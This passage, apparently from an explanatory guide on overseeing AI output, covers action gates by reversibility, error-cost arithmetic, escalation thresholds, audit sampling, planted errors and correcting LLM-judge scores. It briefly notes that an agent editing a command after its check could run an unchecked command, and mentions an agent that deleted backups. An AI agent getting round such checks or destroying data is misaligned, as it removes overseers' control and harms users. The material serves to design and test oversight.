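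The check has to examine the final version of the action. If the agent can edit a command after the check, it can run a command that was never checked. The condition for passing can be a software rule instead of a model's opinion. In *MemTX* (2026), a system that manages agents' stored beliefs, software blocks irreversible actions while relevant beliefs are still tentative. For example, an agent can't issue a refund until it has committed to or dropped the belief that the customer is eligible. The agent may still commit to a false belief.

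### Sorting actions by reversibility

A gate on every action would slow the work and send people too many approval requests, so MemTX leaves reversible actions ungated. Other researchers use finer categories. *POLAR* (2026) separates actions that have an exact inverse, actions that can be reversed only within a limit, and actions that can only be made up for at some loss. It gives no recovery credit to actions that use something up or take effect outside the system. *Revisable by Design* (2026) also counts an action as irreversible if making up for it would take too much. The table combines these ideas with invented examples.

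| Chance of recovery | Example | Where to check |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing to undo | Reading a public file | No gate |
| Exact reversal | Renaming a file | Later scan |
| Reversal within a limit | Placing an order that the buyer can cancel until it ships | Before the limit expires |
| Compensation with some loss | Charging the wrong customer, who gets a refund but has paid an overdraft fee | Gate if the loss could be large |
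| No way back | Emailing a confidential document | Gate |

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) rated 536 agent tools on a five-level scale of this kind. Their rules also account for what the agent asks the tool to do, since the same tool may delete a temporary file or a whole folder. They tested a guard based on these ratings on 2,158 recorded runs. In 29 runs they could trace an attack to a particular action, and the guard would have stopped all 29 for approval. A simpler rule that only separated reading from writing would have stopped 18. The guard added only nine requests for approval across 1,209 harmless runs. But the harmful runs involved deliberate attacks, and ordinary mistakes may follow a different pattern.

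The ratings are uncertain. The labels supplied with the tools differed from the researchers' draft ratings for 118 of 481 tools. A reviewer with AI assistance approved ratings for 148 tools, and 75 of those matched the draft. Waghmare and Sufi also found that recovery depends on whether anyone saved the earlier state and what has changed since. A deletion is reversible if a backup exists, but PocketOS's agent deleted the backups too. A team should keep backups where the agent can't reach them, and practise restoring them before it treats deletion as reversible.

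### The cost of an error

Reversibility affects how much an error costs, and that cost determines how much checking is worthwhile. Take an item that the checker in the earlier worked example has accepted, which has a 2.3% chance of being wrong. The team can use it immediately, run a second checker or ask a person to review it. Suppose the second checker costs 10 cents per item, catches half of the errors that the first one missed, and rejects 5% of correct items, at a cost of $5 per false alarm. The person costs $10 per item and catches 80% of the missed errors. If an uncaught error costs *H* dollars, and correcting a caught one costs nothing, the expected costs per item are:

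automatic acceptance = 0.023*H*

second check = 0.34 + 0.0115*H*

human review = 10 + 0.0046*H*

| Cost of an uncaught error | Automatic acceptance | Second check | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | **$0.23** | $0.46 | $10.05 |
| $500 | $11.50 | **$6.09** | $12.30 |
| $10,000 | $230.00 | $115.34 | **$56.00** |

Automatic acceptance is cheapest if an error costs less than about $30, and human review is cheapest if an error costs more than about $1,400. For a $10,000 error, using both the second checker and the human reviewer would lower the expected cost to about $33, provided they miss errors independently.

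A later scan can change which check is needed by lowering the average cost of an error. Suppose a wrong entry in a customer record costs $20 to fix if a scan finds it and $2,000 if nobody does. Without a scan, the entry warrants human review. With a scan that finds 90% of such errors, the average cost is 0.9 × $20 + 0.1 × $2,000, or $218, and a second check is enough. For an action that could ruin the company, the average is a poor guide, and a gate is sensible even if the average cost doesn't justify one.

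The thresholds also depend on the escape rate. If 10% of accepted items are wrong, as may happen in an unfamiliar field, the threshold at which human review becomes the cheapest option falls from $1,400 to about $320. Zhu and colleagues' experiment on AI-assisted social science offers some support for concentrating human attention on unfamiliar work. Fixed programs and three human approvals cut the failure rate from 88% to 16% on population registers from Qing-dynasty China, the least published of four datasets, and from 64% to 20% on a modern survey of older Chinese adults. Each rate comes from only 25 runs, so the larger gain on the registers could be due to chance.

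### Escalating uncertain cases

A team can save money by running a cheap checker first and sending only its low-confidence cases to a stronger model or a person. The hard part is deciding how high the cheap checker's confidence must be for the team to accept its verdict.

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, developed a way to set that threshold with a statistical guarantee. Their judges read two answers to the same request and predicted which one most people would prefer. The researchers collected human preferences for a few hundred pairs, usually 500. They started with a very strict confidence threshold and gradually lowered it. At each step, they counted how often the judge disagreed with people on the pairs it was confident enough to decide, and calculated an upper limit on the true disagreement rate. They stopped lowering the threshold before that limit exceeded the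 target.

Using the upper limit instead of the observed rate makes a large difference. If a judge disagrees with people on 30 of 300 pairs, the observed rate is 10%, but the 90% upper limit is between 12% and 13%. When the researchers set GPT-4's threshold from the observed rate alone, it met the target in only about half of their trials.

They also needed a better measure of confidence, because the judges' own estimates were far too high. To get one, they showed the judge examples of several people's past choices, asked it to predict each person's preference, and averaged the predictions. On one dataset, this cut the average gap between GPT-4's confidence and its accuracy from 0.22 to 0.10. When they used random choices instead of the people's real ones, the gap still fell to 0.11, so most of the improvement apparently came from averaging over varied prompts.

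In the full system, Mistral-7B judged first, then GPT-3.5, then GPT-4. All three are now old models. The table shows results over 1,000 random splits of the data.

| Task | Target agreement with people | Pairs decided | Trials that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of online posts | 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot answers | 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

The researchers had set the method to meet its target in at least 90% of trials. When GPT-4 judged every chatbot pair, it agreed with people only about 78% of the time. The method reached higher agreement by leaving over a third of those pairs undecided, and a person would have to judge them. People also agreed less with each other on the undecided pairs.

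The guarantee covers agreement with most people, not correctness. It also assumes that the pairs used to set the threshold come from the same source as the later ones. The guarantee still held when Jung and colleagues tested it on answers from models that had written none of the answers in the first set, but they did not test it on new kinds of work.

Suppose a judge's confident verdicts are right 95% of the time on familiar items and 50% of the time on unfamiliar ones. If 10% of those verdicts are on unfamiliar items, 90.5% are right overall, which meets a 90% target. If the unfamiliar share rises to half, only 72.5% are right. The judge is still just as confident, so it escalates no more cases than before.

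Even when the guarantee holds, it allows some errors through, which are the ones the judge makes with confidence. Escalating only when checkers disagree also misses errors, because checkers can share them, and even Kohli's panel of nine was sometimes unanimously wrong.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) point out in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that undecided cases can also distort comparisons between author models. If most of one model's wrong answers end up undecided, its score on the remaining answers will be too high.

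### Sampling the accepted work

Since flagged items can't reveal missed errors, a team has to draw a random sample of accepted items and have someone check them thoroughly.

If the escape rate, the share of accepted items that are wrong, is *x*, the chance that a random sample of *n* accepted items contains no errors is (1 − *x*)^*n*. For 300 items and an escape rate of 1%, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A team that finds no errors in 300 items can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the escape rate is below about 1%. This limit is roughly 3/*n*, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 items without an error.

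This assumes that the audit catches every error. If it catches only 80%, an escape rate of 1.25% would appear as 1%, so the limit rises from 1% to about 1.25%. The relevant catch rate is for errors that the checker missed, which tend to be subtle. If the audit catches only 30% of those, the limit rises to about 3.3%.

The upper limit on the error rate rises quickly as an audit finds errors. If the audit finds three errors in 300 items, the observed rate is 1%, but the 95% upper limit is about 2.6% if the audit catches every error and 3.2% if it catches 80% of them.

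To estimate the catch rate as well, the team must know how many rejected items were really wrong. In the worked example, the checker rejected 800 wrong items and accepted 8,750 items in total. Suppose a perfect audit of 300 accepted items finds seven errors. That suggests about 204 missed errors and a catch rate of about 80%. But with so few errors in the sample, the true number missed could plausibly be from about 80 to 415, so the catch rate could be between 66% and 91%.

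The auditor should not know the checker's verdict, since people tend to defer to it. Mixing in some rejected items helps hide the verdict. The team can take a larger sample from new or risky kinds of work, as long as it reports the escape rate for each kind separately or weights the results by how common each kind is. Otherwise the oversampled kinds will distort the overall escape rate.

### Planted errors

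When errors are rare, a random sample may contain too few to measure the catch rate. A team can instead insert known mistakes into correct work and count how many the checker rejects. If it rejects 90 of 100 planted errors, its catch rate for errors of that kind is probably between 82% and 95%.

A test with planted errors overstates the real catch rate if those errors are easier to spot than natural ones. Suppose a checker catches 95% of plain errors, such as a misplaced decimal point, and 40% of subtle ones, such as a correct figure from the wrong year. Half of the natural errors are subtle, but only a tenth of the planted ones are. The test gives a catch rate of 89.5%, while the rate for natural errors is 67.5%. In a batch with 1,000 natural errors, a team relying on the test would expect 105 to get through, but 325 would.

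Reporting a separate catch rate for each kind of error reduces this problem, because the team can then weight the rates by how often each kind occurs in real work. The best test errors are ones that previously got past the checker, adapted to new items. Errors invented by a model or a staff member cover only the mistakes that their inventor thought of. The test set should also include omissions, which checkers often miss.

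Planted errors can also test human reviewers and auditors, which is one way to estimate the 80% in the audit calculation. The team needs a list of every planted error and software that removes them all before anyone uses the work.

### Capture-recapture

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching and marking some animals, releasing them, and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The same calculation can estimate how many errors two checkers both missed.

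Suppose checker A finds 40 errors in a document and checker B finds 30, with 24 in common. B has found 24 of A's 40 errors, or 60%. If B finds 60% of all errors, its 30 errors imply a total of 50. More generally:

estimated total = (errors found by A × errors found by B) / errors found by both

Together, the checkers found 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 different errors, which leaves an estimated 4 that neither found. A found 24 of B's 30 errors, so its estimated catch rate is 80%.

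As in the earlier example of conference reviewers, the estimate is too low if both checkers tend to miss the same things. Suppose a document has 80 errors, and each checker has an 80% chance of finding each of the 40 easy ones and a 20% chance of finding each of the 40 hard ones. On average, each checker finds 40 errors, about 27 of which the other also finds. The formula then gives a total of 59 errors instead of 80, so the team would believe that 6 remain undetected when 27 do. Gorbett and colleagues make a similar objection to methods that estimate error rates from agreement between models, because those methods usually assume that the models' errors are independent.

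The calculation is also sensitive to small changes in the overlap. If A and B had shared 20 errors instead of 24, the estimate would be 60 errors in total, with 10 unfound. Someone must confirm each reported error before the calculation, because false alarms raise the counts and usually reduce the overlap. If the checkers specialise in different kinds of error, the overlap will be small and the estimate too high.

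### Correcting a reported score

Teams often use a checker to score an author model, and report the share of answers it accepts as the model's accuracy. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to correct that score for the checker's mistakes. Let *p* be the share of answers accepted, *c* the catch rate and *s* the share of correct answers that the checker accepts. Then

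corrected accuracy = (*p* + *c* − 1) / (*c* + *s* − 1)

In the worked example, the checker has *c* = 80% and *s* = 95%, and it accepts 87.5% of the items. The formula gives 0.675/0.75, or 90%, the author's true accuracy.

Without the correction, scores tend to be too high for weak models and too low for strong ones. With *c* = 70% and *s* = 90%, a model that is right 50% of the time scores 60% and one that is right 90% of the time scores 84%, so the measured difference is 24 points instead of 40.

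To estimate *c* and *s*, the team needs a calibration set, which is a sample of answers that both people and the checker have marked. Lee and colleagues also provide a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in this set. In one of their examples, an interval 10 points wide requires about 200 human-marked answers, even with unlimited checker verdicts. In simulations, their intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time, while intervals based on the raw score almost always missed it.

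The correction works even if the new answers are more or less accurate than those in the calibration set. But it assumes that *c* and *s* stay the same, which may fail when a different model writes the answers, since stronger models make errors that are harder to catch. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example in which two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions and Mistral Large judged the answers.

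| Method | Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True answers | +4.8 | |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected with one shared calibration set | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| The same formula with a calibration set for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ with a calibration set for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Correcting with a shared calibration set made the error worse. The judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, with a *c* + *s* − 1 of 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen. The formula divides by this quantity, so small mistakes in the estimates grow very large when it is close to zero. PPI++, which adjusts the accuracy measured on human-marked answers using the judge's other verdicts, relies less on a poor judge. It got the direction of the difference right but exaggerated its size.

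Fiedler therefore recommends reporting *c* + *s* − 1 for each author model and making weaker claims when it is low or differs between models. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into the estimate differently and allows them to vary between groups of answers. None of these corrections identifies which accepted answers are wrong.

### How many true labels a checker can save

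Human marking is expensive, so teams would like to mark a few answers and have a checker mark the rest. Dorner and colleagues proved a limit on the savings. Suppose the checker's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the model that wrote the answers. Then no method that yields unbiased scores can reduce the number of human-marked answers needed by more than half. If a given precision takes 1,000 human-marked answers without a checker, it takes at least 500 with one, even if the checker judges a million more.

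The number of labels a checker saves depends on the correlation *r* between its verdicts and the truth. Adding its verdicts helps at most as much as multiplying the number of labeled answers by 1/(1 − *r*²). Under the theorem's conditions, *r*² can't exceed one half, so the multiplier can't exceed 2. The correlation can be much lower than the agreement rate suggests. For example, a checker that accepts every answer saves no labels, however often it agrees with the truth.

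In experiments on multiple-choice questions and chatbot answers, the possible gain was often well below a factor of two. It exceeded two only when a leading model judged a much weaker one. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts increased the gain, but it stayed below a factor of two when the judge was weaker than the model it judged.

The theorem doesn't rule out larger savings when checking is much easier than doing the task, or when the checker is a specialist that makes far fewer mistakes than the author. It applies only to measuring a model's average accuracy, so a weak checker may still help find individual errors. But a team testing a new model that is better than its checker should expect to pay for nearly as much expert marking as it would without the checker.

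### A complete procedure for dosage tables

Suppose a publisher is preparing a digital drug handbook for vets who treat birds and reptiles. A model has extracted 10,000 doses from research papers, and 500 of them are wrong. The checker is another model that knows a lot about human medicine but little about these animals. All the numbers in this example are invented.

The handbook's publisher runs the check before release, because an injection can't be undone. A veterinary pharmacist writes the specification: each entry must give the species, drug, dose per kilogram, route and interval, and cite a passage that supports them. The team then takes 100 errors from corrections to earlier handbooks and plants similar ones in correct entries. The checker catches 95% of the wrong units but only 40% of the doses meant for another species, so the publisher has the software send the pharmacist every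 entry whose source is about a different species, however confident the checker is. The pharmacist will also read every entry for drugs whose effective dose is close to a dangerous one.

| Layer | Wrong entries it sees | Result | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that checks units, arithmetic and missing fields | 500 | Catches 200 | Plausible doses from the wrong row or species |
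| Model that reads the source but not the author's explanation | 300 | Rejects 150, leaves 60 undecided, accepts 90 | Unfamiliar errors that it accepts with confidence |
| Pharmacist who reads 800 undecided entries and 400 accepted ones for risky drugs | 75 | Catches 60 | Slips, and mistakes in the source |

Of the 75 wrong entries the pharmacist reviews, the model had left 60 undecided and accepted 15. The pharmacist misses 15 of the 75, and never sees another 75 wrong entries that the model accepted. If the team corrects every error it caught, 90 of the 10,000 entries are still wrong, an escape rate of 0.9%.

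The publisher doesn't know this number, so a second pharmacist audits 300 random entries without seeing the earlier verdicts. In a trial where both pharmacists read the same entries, this auditor appeared to catch about 80% of errors, though the true figure may be lower if they overlook the same things. The audit finds two errors, about as many as expected, so the 95% upper limit on the escape rate is 2.6%.

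Both errors have the same cause. The paper gave the dose for the pure drug, but the entry applied it to a salt of the drug, which weighs more. A search for similar entries brings the number corrected to 40, leaving 50 wrong. The publisher now needs a new random sample, because the old one describes the handbook before the corrections.

The auditor could show that the escape rate is below 1% by reading about 375 entries and finding no errors. But at the true rate of 0.5%, the chance of finding none is only about 22%. A sample of 1,500 is more realistic. The auditor would find about six errors, which would put the upper limit just under 1%. That is more reading than the first pharmacist did in the whole review, so the publisher might accept a looser limit for the low-risk drugs.

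After release, the software records which source and version each entry came from. When a vet reports a wrong dose, the team can withdraw the entry, check others from the same paper, and add the mistake to its planted errors. These reports matter most when the dose was already wrong in the original paper, because the model, the pharmacist and the auditor all compare the entry with that paper and can all approve it. A second, independent source would expose some of these errors, but a rarely studied species may not have one.
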